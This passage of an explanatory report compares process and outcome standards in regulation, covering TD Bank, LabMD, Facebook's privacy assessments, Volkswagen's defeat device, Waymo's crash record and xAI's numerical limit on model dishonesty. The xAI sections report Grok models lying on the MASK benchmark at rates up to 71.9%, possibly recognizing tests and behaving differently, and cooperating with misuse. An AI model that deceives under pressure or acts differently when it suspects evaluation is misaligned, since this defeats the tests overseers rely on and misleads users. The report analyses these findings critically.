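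Banks complain that this system makes them spend money on paperwork that investigators will never use. Regulators now partly agree. When FinCEN proposed changes in November 2026 to the rules on checking customers, the chairman of the FDIC (2026), another bank regulator, argued that banks would do better with more freedom to concentrate on the greatest threats. But filing many reports can be useful, because even a report that no detective opens can contribute to a pattern. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes how FinCEN used 33,904 reports to identify about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity linked to digital asset scams.

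The TD Bank case also shows how the remedy can be misused. The bank's managers approved changes to the rules for high-risk countries only if the changes would not increase false alarms. Reducing worthless alerts is a sensible goal, but the bank also used it to justify not looking for suspicious transactions.

### FinCEN's attempt to require "effective" programs

In July 2024, three months before the guilty pleas, FinCEN proposed to require that programs be "effective" as well as reasonably designed, which suggests a move toward judging programs by their results. FinCEN never completed that rule. On April 7, 2026, it issued a new proposal that, according to the accounting firm BDO, withdraws and replaces the old one.

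The new version also aims at effectiveness but defines a bank's duty mostly by procedure. According to the consultancy K2 Integrity, a bank would have to establish a program and then maintain it by implementing it "in all material respects". Its policies would still have to be reasonably designed, and Greenberg Traurig reports that an effective program need not prevent every minor misuse. This is therefore still a process standard, with more emphasis on whether the bank carries out its written program.

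The proposal would also restrain examiners, who should not substitute their own subjective judgment for a bank's risk-based and reasonably designed program, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, under which enforcement would focus on "significant or systemic" failures. All of these were still proposals when Morrison Foerster reviewed them on October 26, 2026.

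Most of what TD Bank did would presumably count as systemic under any of these wordings. The clearinghouse gap is a harder case. When a regulator discovered it, the bank replied that it had historically rated those transfers as low risk, but it later could not find any document supporting this, and in its own records it had rated them as medium risk. If someone had written a plausible memo in 2012 justifying the low rating, an examiner applying the new proposal would have to decide whether rejecting the memo meant enforcing the rule or substituting her own judgment for the bank's.

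## LabMD and Facebook: what the Federal Trade Commission required of data safeguards

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, judges companies' data security with much less law to apply than the SEC or FinCEN has. Congress has never passed a general data security statute, so the FTC relies on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". DFRLab's *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024) traces how the FTC turned that prohibition into a duty to protect consumers' data reasonably well between 2002 and 2024.

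### A broken promise and inadequate care

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. In a data security case, the company has usually set the standard itself, for instance by telling customers that it encrypts their data. The earliest cases in the study were all deception cases, beginning in 2002 with Microsoft, which the FTC accused of misrepresenting its security practices.

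A practice can be unfair even if the company made no promise about it. Under section 5(n) of the Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs it. Customers can rarely inspect a company's servers, so the second condition is usually easy to meet.

The FTC often alleges both deception and unreasonable security practices. The survey company ClixSense told users that it used "the latest security and encryption techniques". According to the law firm Fenwick, the FTC alleged that this statement was deceptive because ClixSense stored passwords unencrypted. The FTC also called ClixSense's practices unreasonable because staff had installed a browser extension that let hackers access the personal information of 6.6 million people.

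If deception were the only test, a company could protect itself by promising less, as SFX could have done by writing a thinner compliance manual. AI developers have the same incentive now that OpenAI is the target of deception claims. The unfairness test applies whatever a company has promised, but it leaves the FTC to decide how much security is enough.

The FTC required companies to maintain "reasonable" data security. Its chairwoman, Ramirez (2016), explained in *In the Matter of LabMD, Inc* that what is reasonable depends on how much data a company holds, how sensitive the data is, the size and complexity of the business, and the cost of better tools. She cited a federal appeals court that had described the test as a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a $20,000 encryption tool would cut the chance of a $10 million theft from 3% to 1%. It would prevent $200,000 in expected losses, so a company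 that refused to buy it would be acting unreasonably.

The FTC does not need precise figures for this, and its complaints rely more on what a company should have known. DFRLab found that they cite expert warnings, earlier attacks, cheap remedies and the FTC's own past cases. One complaint noted that free software for protecting stored passwords had been available since 2008. Another faulted the alcohol delivery company Drizly for repeating mistakes that the FTC had described in a 2018 complaint against Uber. Citing evidence that predates a breach only partly addresses the problem of hindsight, because the FTC picks out the relevant warnings after it learns which weakness mattered.

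The FTC's standard for data security is mainly a process standard, because the agency does not require perfect security or treat a breach as proof of a violation. But the unfairness test also requires actual or likely injury. The SEC could fine Two Point for a useless manual without considering whether any client had suffered, whereas the FTC has to connect bad security to harm, which it struggled to do in its case against LabMD.

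### A patient file on a music-sharing network

LabMD was a Georgia laboratory that tested patients for cancer and held personal data on more than 750,000 people. In about 2005, its billing manager violated company policy by installing LimeWire, a file-sharing program, to download music at work. She set the program to share her entire "My Documents" folder. Most of the 950 files in it were music or videos, but one was a 1,718-page insurance report with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and medical test codes of about 9,300 patients. For about 11 months, anyone on the file-sharing network, which had two to five million users online at a time, could download the report.

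Tiversa, a security company, found the file in February 2008. Part of its business was searching such networks for sensitive documents and offering to help the owners. It falsely told LabMD that the file was spreading and offered its services. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa reported it to the FTC. The Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), an early ruling in LabMD's appeal, recounts that Tiversa's chief executive wanted LabMD "at the top of the list" of breached companies that Tiversa gave the agency.

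The FTC still had strong evidence about LabMD's procedures. Ramirez found that LabMD had no system for detecting intruders and that nobody looked at its firewall logs except to fix a slow connection. At least six employees used "labmd" as their password. The company gave staff essentially no security training, although its own compliance program called for it, and people in the billing department knew that their manager used LimeWire.

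The evidence of injury was much weaker. Michael Chappell, the administrative judge who first heard the case, dismissed it in 2015. According to the FTC's summary of his decision, the agency's lawyers had proved at best the "possibility" of harm. Nobody had shown that anyone downloaded the file except Tiversa, which shared it only with the FTC and an academic researcher. California police had found paper records from LabMD, listing about 600 people, in the home of two suspects who later pleaded no contest to identity theft. But the FTC's lawyers could not show that those records had ever been on LabMD's network.

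The FTC's commissioners overruled Chappell in 2016 on two grounds. The first was that exposing medical information is itself a substantial injury, whether or not a thief uses it. Some of the tests in the file were for HIV and herpes.

The second ground was that the exposure was "likely" to cause further injury. Chappell had read "likely" as "probable". Ramirez read it as a significant risk, so a small chance of a very serious injury could be enough. She relied on an older case about tractors that could spray burning fuel, in which accidents had occurred at a rate below 0.001% but had killed or disfigured people. She also wrote that the FTC must assess the likelihood of harm as it stood at the time of the practice, ignoring what happened later. The SEC takes the same approach to whether procedures were reasonably designed, as do the sentencing guidelines.

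Clay Shields, an expert for the FTC, argued that even if each user had only a one in a million chance of downloading the file, a network with millions of users would produce many downloads over weeks or months. The arithmetic is correct, but the one in a million figure was an illustration, and the only known downloader was a company whose business was finding such files. But the lack of known victims is weak evidence that no one was harmed, because LabMD never told the patients about the exposure and people usually cannot discover such a leak for themselves.

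The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, doubted both grounds when it suspended the FTC's order in 2016. It was not convinced that intangible harm counted, and it did not think "likely" could include "something that has a low likelihood". These views were preliminary. In its final decision in 2018, the court assumed without deciding that LabMD's security had been unfair, and it struck down the order for a different reason.

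### Why the court would not enforce an order to be reasonable

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It must first obtain an order governing the company's conduct, and can seek penalties if the company disobeys. LabMD's order required it to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards appropriate to its size and activities and to the sensitivity of its data. The FTC had used much the same wording since its 2002 settlement with Microsoft, and almost every other company given such an order had agreed to it.

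In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat considered what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce this order. Suppose the FTC complained that LabMD's program lacked a particular measure. Its expert would testify that every reasonable program includes the measure, and LabMD's equally qualified expert would testify that it is unnecessary. Because the order does not mention the measure, the judge hearing the complaint would have no basis for preferring either expert. The FTC would lose because it must prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence.

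If the judge instead sided with the FTC and told LabMD to adopt x, Tjoflat argued, the judge would be rewriting the order at a hearing meant only to enforce it. If x was not enough, the FTC could demand y, and later z, and the court would eventually be running LabMD's business on the FTC's instructions. He concluded that the order was unenforceable because it held LabMD to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". A narrow order to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs might have been upheld.

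Judges and juries regularly choose between experts on reasonable care in negligence cases, and Tjoflat thought that the FTC had taken its standard from negligence law. But a negligence case usually decides who pays for a past accident, while a company under an order faces penalties for its future conduct and needs to know in advance what would violate the order. The ruling is about such orders and does not affect the SEC's rule for investment advisers, although that rule also contains the words "reasonably designed".

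Tjoflat's hypothetical also leaves out the clearer parts of LabMD's order. The company had to put someone in charge of security, assess its risks, test its safeguards, document the program in writing and hire an outside assessor every two years. A court could easily tell whether LabMD had done these things, so the FTC could have enforced the requirement to have a program, and perhaps LabMD's adherence to it. But the court could not tell from the order whether the program was good enough, so the FTC could not have enforced that. A regulator will struggle to enforce an order that says only that a program must be reasonable, even though it can condemn a program as unreasonable after something goes wrong.

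LabMD had been out of business for four years by the time it won, and it blamed its closure on the cost of fighting the FTC. When the court suspended the order in 2016, LabMD had less than $5,000 in cash and kept its remaining patient records on an unplugged computer in a locked room.

### More specific orders after LabMD

The FTC described its response in a January 2020 blog post. Its seven orders in 2019 still required a comprehensive program but added specific safeguards, such as encryption, yearly training and prompt software updates. InfoTrax, which ran web portals for direct sellers, had to run penetration tests every year, according to Mondaq. In such a test, hired experts try to break into a company's systems. A judge can check whether InfoTrax ran the tests without deciding what a reasonable program looks like.

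The FTC chose these safeguards to fix the failures alleged in each complaint, so they are best suited to preventing the same kind of breach from happening again. They are also minimum requirements. A company could run an easy penetration test every year and learn little from it.

Milch and Bieler (2020), in *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*, observed that the word "reasonableness" had disappeared from the newest orders, but they thought its replacement left the FTC in a position that was not much better. Meal, Visser and colleagues (2020), in *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved*, were just as unimpressed. Few companies are likely to test the new wording in court. The FTC has brought more than 80 data security actions, which its guide for businesses, *Start with security*, describes as settlements without any court findings. They are therefore no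 stronger as law than the SEC's settled orders.

The new orders also put pressure on executives by requiring companies to present their security program to the board every year and a senior officer to certify compliance. To support this, the FTC cited a study as showing that breaches are 35% less likely when the head of information security belongs to top management. But the passage it quotes in a footnote is about IT executives and breach reports, so some of the difference may reflect what companies disclosed. In Drizly's case, the FTC also made the chief executive personally responsible. For ten years, he must set up a security program at any company he runs that collects data on more than 25,000 people.

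### Facebook's favorable assessments

Facebook had the opposite problem to LabMD's. It knew exactly which controls its assessor would test, because it had chosen them.

In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about privacy. Help Net Security's *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty* recounts that the resulting 2012 order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how it protected or shared personal information and required it to maintain a reasonable privacy program. Facebook also had to hire an independent assessor within 180 days and then every two years for twenty years. It chose the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

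In its report on the period from February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users (quoted by the privacy group EPIC, 2018). The FTC asked assessors to certify almost exactly that in its standard orders, and the same phrase appears in the order against LabMD.

But the data-mining firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the personal data of up to 87 million Facebook users, and Facebook knew about the misuse during the period that PwC assessed. The Associated Press' *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) noted that it was unclear from the heavily redacted report whether Facebook had told PwC. If Facebook did not tell PwC, the assessment depended too much on what the company chose to disclose. If it did, PwC gave the program a clean report despite knowing about one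 of the largest known misuses of Facebook data.

The redactions make it impossible to say exactly which check failed, but the way these assessments worked explains much of the failure. One weakness was that they started from management's own assertions. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, Gray (2018) classified them as attestations, in which managers describe their controls and state that they work, and the accountant then tests that statement. Facebook described its first assessment in much the same way in a 2013 letter to the FTC, published by EPIC (2013), saying that the report documented "our assertions and controls" and explained how PwC had tested each one.

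Facebook also chose the controls. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an auditor measures a company against criteria set beforehand, while this kind of assessor certifies that the company meets a standard it set for itself. Nobody tests for controls the company left out, so their absence does not count as a failure.

The scope was also narrow. The FTC apparently questioned how far PwC had examined the companies Facebook had acquired. The reply, in letters that EPIC (2018) obtained, was that even the acquired companies that still operated independently "benefited from a number of controls tested by" PwC, which is much less than testing the controls at each company. Cambridge Analytica posed a similar problem. The misuse took place after the data had left Facebook's systems, so PwC could have found every control on Facebook's list in working order without learning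 where the data had gone.

Google's experience suggests that this failure extended beyond PwC's Facebook team. Google agreed to a similar order in 2011. In 2012, PwC reported that Google had a comprehensive privacy program, and the same year the FTC took Google to court for violating the order. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* points out that the assessments did not prompt the FTC to act against either company. The FTC acted against Google after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it negotiated both orders, later said "we probably would write them differently".

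A company can easily pass a review against a list of controls that it wrote itself, even if the reviewer is independent. Outside reviews of AI safety policies carry the same risk when the developer supplies the list. This problem differs from the one in LabMD, and solving one can make the other worse. Facebook's controls were specific enough to test because Facebook had filled in the details.

### The $5 billion penalty and a tougher assessor

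In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their data. It did not admit wrongdoing. The FTC called the penalty one of the largest the US government had ever imposed for any violation, though MPR News (2019) noted that Facebook had taken in nearly $56 billion the year before.

The ban on misrepresentation proved the most useful part of the 2012 order, since a court can compare what Facebook told its users with what it did without deciding what a reasonable privacy program contains. Because Facebook settled, no court had to consider whether its duty to keep such a program was any clearer than LabMD's.

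Under the new order, Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance and can face civil or criminal penalties if he certifies falsely. The FTC must approve the assessor, whose reports go to an independent privacy committee of Facebook's board as well as to the government. The data security orders of 2019 contain similar changes. Assessors must identify the evidence for their conclusions, including their own sampling and interviews, and must keep their working papers for the FTC. Every two years, the FTC can reject an assessor.

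The first assessor under Facebook's new order, the consulting firm Protiviti, was much more critical than PwC had been. Its 2021 report was 230 pages long and covered only six months. MLex quotes the report's conclusion that "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy program showed that "substantial additional work is required". In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Facebook's privacy chief, Protti (2021), instead emphasized that the agreement had already improved virtually every aspect of the company's approach to privacy.

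Protiviti's criticism is encouraging, but the new rules for assessors may not have caused it. Facebook had just rebuilt the program, so it would probably have had gaps whoever assessed it. Protiviti also knew that the press and Congress had criticized PwC's reports for years.

### The case for assessors and flexible orders

Al Gidari, a privacy lawyer who represented Google in the FTC's 2011 investigation, defended assessments in an interview with Axios (2019). He argued that internal processes work well because when they fail, people lose their jobs and companies face prosecution. He also said that nobody could formally audit dozens of products regularly. His second argument is better. For the first assessment, PwC spent fifteen weeks at Facebook's headquarters and held more than 65 meetings, and a full audit of every product would have taken far longer. It is also worthwhile to test whether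 a company's stated controls operate, which TD Bank's auditors did not do.

Some of the blame belongs to people who expected too much of the assessments. In Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, the law professor Chris Hoofnagle complains that policymakers mistake them for formal audits. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum suggested that any FTC official who confused the two should stay after work and write "An assessment is not an audit" a hundred times.

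Gray would ideally have the FTC stop relying on companies' attestations altogether, but according to Gizmodo, she also proposed ways to improve them. The FTC could require assessors to trace how consumer data moves through a company's systems and to analyze any violations that occurred during the period under review. Under the second requirement, PwC would have had to ask Facebook about known misuse of data, and Facebook would have had to mention Cambridge Analytica or lie.

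There is also a good case for flexible orders, because the FTC's orders usually last twenty years and technology changes much faster. When the FTC wrote Microsoft's order in 2002, it could hardly have listed the safe storage of cloud access keys, which it later required of Uber. But Microsoft's general duty to identify new risks and adjust its safeguards would have covered the keys as soon as they became a danger.

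## Volkswagen, Waymo and xAI: judging by measured results

The FTC's order against LabMD demanded "reasonable" security without saying what that was. A numerical limit seems to avoid this problem. If the law allows a car 0.07 grams of a pollutant per mile, a judge can compare the reading with the limit and doesn't need an expert to say what is reasonable. But measured results can fail in other ways. Volkswagen rigged the test. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has plenty of evidence about ordinary crashes, but its cars have only just driven enough miles for even a perfect record to show much about deaths. The AI developer xAI set a limit, published a score above it and released the model anyway.

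### Volkswagen's laboratory scores

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. US regulators limited the Volkswagen diesels sold from 2009 onwards to 0.07 grams of these gases per mile in a laboratory test. A technician puts the car's drive wheels on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments sample the exhaust. This is a test limit, because it applies to the laboratory result and not to the pollution on the road or the illness it causes.

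The fixed schedule makes different cars' scores comparable, but it also means carmakers know exactly what the test will involve. In its notice of violation of September 18, 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described how Volkswagen used this knowledge. The car's software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the federal test, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. On the road it switched to weaker settings, and emissions rose to 10 to 40 times the limit, depending on the type of driving. Nearly 500,000 cars in the United States had this software.

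The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, and engineers at West Virginia University exposed the fraud without looking for it. The council hoped to show that diesels sold in the United States were cleaner than European ones, and it hired the engineers to measure the emissions of three cars on the road. The engineers put portable instruments in the cars and drove one of them, a Volkswagen Passat, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit and a Volkswagen Jetta 15 to 35 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed the standard test in a California state laboratory.

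The group published these results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and that December it began recalling cars for a software update. California's regulators then retested the updated cars and still found too much pollution. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

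The laboratory scores were accurate, so a regulator that could enforce only the test limit would have had no case. But US law also bans "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emission controls in normal driving. That ban concerns how the company designed the car, and it applies even if the car passes every test.

A pure outcome standard would have worked badly here. Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health*, estimated that the extra pollution had caused or would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States, with a plausible range of 10 to 150. Nobody can identify these people, so regulators need a proxy for the harm. They responded by making their tests less predictable. A week after its notice, the EPA told carmakers that it might test their cars under other driving conditions, and from 2017 the European Union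 required road tests for new models.

### Counting Waymo's crashes

Car crashes are much easier to count than deaths from air pollution. Waymo has a public web page comparing its crash record with that of human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing an injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, or roughly 182 in total instead of 1,023.

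Waymo did this analysis itself, but it had limited room to choose flattering data. Its crash counts come from reports that federal regulators require, which cover any contact that allegedly caused damage or injury, whoever was at fault. Waymo publishes a list of the reports it used so that outsiders can repeat the count. The human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven. For these, Waymo includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

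Two problems affect the size of Waymo's advantage, but neither comes close to reversing the result. The human figure is less certain than Waymo's because people do not report every crash to the police. Waymo adjusts for this using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would fall to about 74%. The San Francisco area also has a large influence on the total because the human crash rate there is so high. It supplied 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers. Waymo's advantage was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, the lowest of its five areas.

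Independent researchers also found an advantage, though a smaller one. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers'. The institute studied an earlier period and included crashes without injuries, so its figure doesn't contradict Waymo's.

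Developers of AI models have no data comparable to Waymo's. Waymo knows how many miles its cars drove, has to report their crashes, and can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. An AI developer may know how many conversations its model had, but it will not hear about most of the harm that resulted, and it has no obvious human rate to use for comparison.

### What a record without failures can prove

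Even on the road, the worst outcomes are rare. A fleet that has driven n miles without a fatal crash may still have a true fatal crash rate well above zero, but a short calculation gives a limit on how high that rate could plausibly be.

Assume that every mile carries the same small probability p of a fatal crash, whatever happened on the other miles. The probability of getting through one mile safely is 1 − p, so the probability of getting through all n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the more surprising a perfect record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

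(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A machine that has worked 300 times in a row could still plausibly fail up to 1% of the time. That 1% is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the record, not an estimate of the actual rate, which might be zero.

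Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, used this reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safer than human drivers. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had a lower rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

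A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the RAND distance. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even a fleet with no deaths would barely have shown that it was safer. The national rate is also a poor comparison for taxis on city streets, since it includes freeways and country roads.

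Waymo gets a much clearer result by counting deaths and serious injuries together. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With three events, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 7.75/n, or 0.029 per million miles, which is roughly a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. A regulator judging by results can often get an answer sooner by counting a less severe, more common harm, if it has the same causes as the severe one.

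All these calculations assume that the miles are alike. But Waymo changes its software and moves into new areas, so some of its 271.3 million miles were driven by older software on different streets. Assuming that past results apply to newer models is even harder to defend when estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, which may depend on abilities that earlier models lacked.

### California's freeway bar

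In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept operating on city streets.

Under a pure outcome standard, California would have had no reason to act, because nobody had been hurt and Waymo's overall record was excellent. But that record compares Waymo with human drivers only on surface streets, not on freeways, where speeds are higher and a car that drives into a work zone can kill people. Several cars also made the same kind of mistake. Unlike one human driver's misreading of a road closure, a fault in shared software can affect every car that meets the same conditions, so regulators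 who wait for the injury rate to rise may see many injuries at once.

Barring Waymo from freeways could still cause harm. Some passengers will make the same trips with human drivers, and more of them will be injured if Waymo's safety advantage on city streets carries over to freeways. California had no data to settle whether it does, and it judged the company by how its cars had behaved.

Waymo doesn't rely on its crash record alone either. It describes the comparison as a check made after the fact. It has to decide whether its cars are ready for the road before they have driven the miles that would prove the decision right, so it uses a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough.

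### xAI's limit on lying

On August 20, 2025, xAI published its *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025), which set one of the few numerical limits in any frontier safety policy. Elon Musk founded the company, which makes the Grok models and changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The framework's criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". xAI reasoned that a tendency to deceive may make people more likely to lose control of an AI system.

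MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains that many earlier tests of honesty measured accuracy instead. A model that sincerely repeats a popular myth is wrong but not lying. To distinguish lies from errors, MASK needs evidence of what the model believes, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the three steps MASK uses to obtain it.

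1. The tester gives the model a reason to lie. Suppose the instructions cast it as a spokesperson for a tobacco company, and a customer asks whether smoking causes cancer.
2. The tester asks about the same fact in a separate, neutral setting to find out what the model believes.
3. The tester compares the answers. If the model consistently says in the neutral setting that smoking causes cancer but tells the customer that it does not, the answer to the customer counts as a lie.

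The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Evasive answers do not count as lies, nor do false answers when the model has no consistent belief. A model with a dishonesty rate of 49% therefore did not necessarily tell the truth in the other 51% of cases.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure among the benchmark's more than 1,500 examples. Some examples prompt the model to invent statistics or continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. Others test whether it will stand by a false statement it has just made. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on the benchmark but no more honest.

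This may reveal little about severe risks. The LessWrong forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful aims of its own. A model that writes tobacco propaganda when told to is arguably too obedient. But developers rely partly on what models report about their own work, so a model that readily states falsehoods under pressure has a real weakness. The policy did not explain why a rate just below one half would be safe.

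xAI acknowledged that a model may behave differently, intentionally or not, if it can recognize a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do that, but an AI model could learn to do it in training without anyone at the company intending it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model said it might be under test in 9% of a set of simulated scenarios, and notes that the model could also have recognized a test without saying so.

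### Scores above the limit

xAI published its scores, so anyone can check them against the limit.

| Model | Date of score | Dishonesty rate | Version of MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Original |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Original |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Original |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Original |
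| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | Regraded |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | Regraded |

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated six days after the policy. It reports the 71.9% but doesn't mention the limit. xAI wrote that the model was meant for coding, that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, and that the result therefore did "not currently pose serious concerns". It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because that training taught the model to answer any request without clear criminal intent.

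The policy contained no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledged in the model card that people could use this one for general chat. Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, also argues that the excuse gets the risk backwards. A coding model works as an agent, running commands and changing files, so loss of control is arguably a greater danger there than in a chat window. (Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, and has no connection with the SEC's Daniel Gallagher in the cases above.)

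xAI did have a possible defense. The last section of its policy allowed that, for a particular type of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks shown by a benchmark. But its example was a release to trusted parties who would use a model's hacking skills for defense, and xAI did not invoke the clause for Grok Code Fast 1 or describe any such weighing. If the clause covers any product the company wants to sell, the limit doesn't limit anything.

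The coding argument did not apply to the next model, which xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes as a general-purpose model that developers can run with or without a reasoning step before it answers. Without reasoning, it lied on 63% of the questions. Adding an instruction to be truthful reduced this to 54%, still over the limit. The policy said that xAI instructs its models not to deceive users, but according to the card's results section, the instructions xAI deployed with Grok 4 Fast did not explicitly mention deception. Elsewhere, the card says that xAI had adopted the measure described in the policy. xAI advised developers who needed truthful answers to turn reasoning on and add the instruction themselves.

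Grok 4.1 had a dishonesty rate of 49% with reasoning, just under the limit and worse than Grok 4's 43%. Gallagher mislabels this figure an "honesty rate". Treating the 1,000 questions xAI used as a random sample gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the score is not enough to conclude that the model would lie less than half the time on similar questions. A score of 49% still passes a strict test limit, but the margin of error matters a good deal to anyone who takes the score as evidence of safety.

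xAI had a clear result, but nobody outside the company had the power to make it apply its own rule. Data on deaths in driverless cars are still scarce, whereas a score of 71.9% on 1,000 questions is far outside the margin of error. Nothing suggests that xAI rigged these tests as Volkswagen did, and a surprise inspection would have added little, since the company published the damaging figures itself. xAI still deserves some credit for publishing them, because a company that kept its scores secret would have escaped the criticism.

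### How the limit disappeared

xAI kept the limit, along with the clause about benefits, when it rewrote the policy at the end of 2025. xAI (2025) stated that this version complied with SB 53. Once that law took effect in January 2026, breaking the limit could have legal consequences.

In April 2026, xAI reported 27% for Grok 4.20 on "a modified version" of MASK without explaining the modification. It compared this with Grok 4's earlier 43% and called the new model significantly more honest, possibly because it followed instructions better. Some of the improvement may come from the change to the test. Following instructions better also made the model easier to misuse. When a tester replaced its standing instructions with ones that encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of cases, twice Grok 4's rate.

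By July the score had fallen to 0.67%. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* uses "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. This is reasonable in principle, since an actor who denies a murder on stage is not lying. But many of MASK's questions apply pressure by giving the model a role, so the score depends heavily on what the grader considers obvious. The 0.67% therefore doesn't show how far Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.1's 49%. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a rate of 1.90% on the regraded test, which is nearly three times as high but still low.

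By then no limit applied to the score, because the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 does not mention MASK and contains no numerical limits. The company promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and the decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In August, SpaceXAI nevertheless reported that Grok 4.6 was below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, but it gave no figures for them.

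A reasonable argument for the change is that, if MASK scores are weak evidence about catastrophic risk, a careful judgment based on many kinds of evidence should be better than a cutoff on one test. But the 2025 policy was easier to check, because anyone with the policy and a model card could see that 71.9% was more than half. To show that xAI had broken the 2026 version, a critic would have to prove that the company had not really judged the risk acceptable, or had skipped the assessment it promised.

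## OpenAI and California's rule that developers follow their own framework

In August 2025, when xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying, its safety policy was voluntary. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has since given such policies legal force, and the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that does not follow its own policy. The law took effect in January 2026, and within six weeks the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking it.

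### What SB 53 requires

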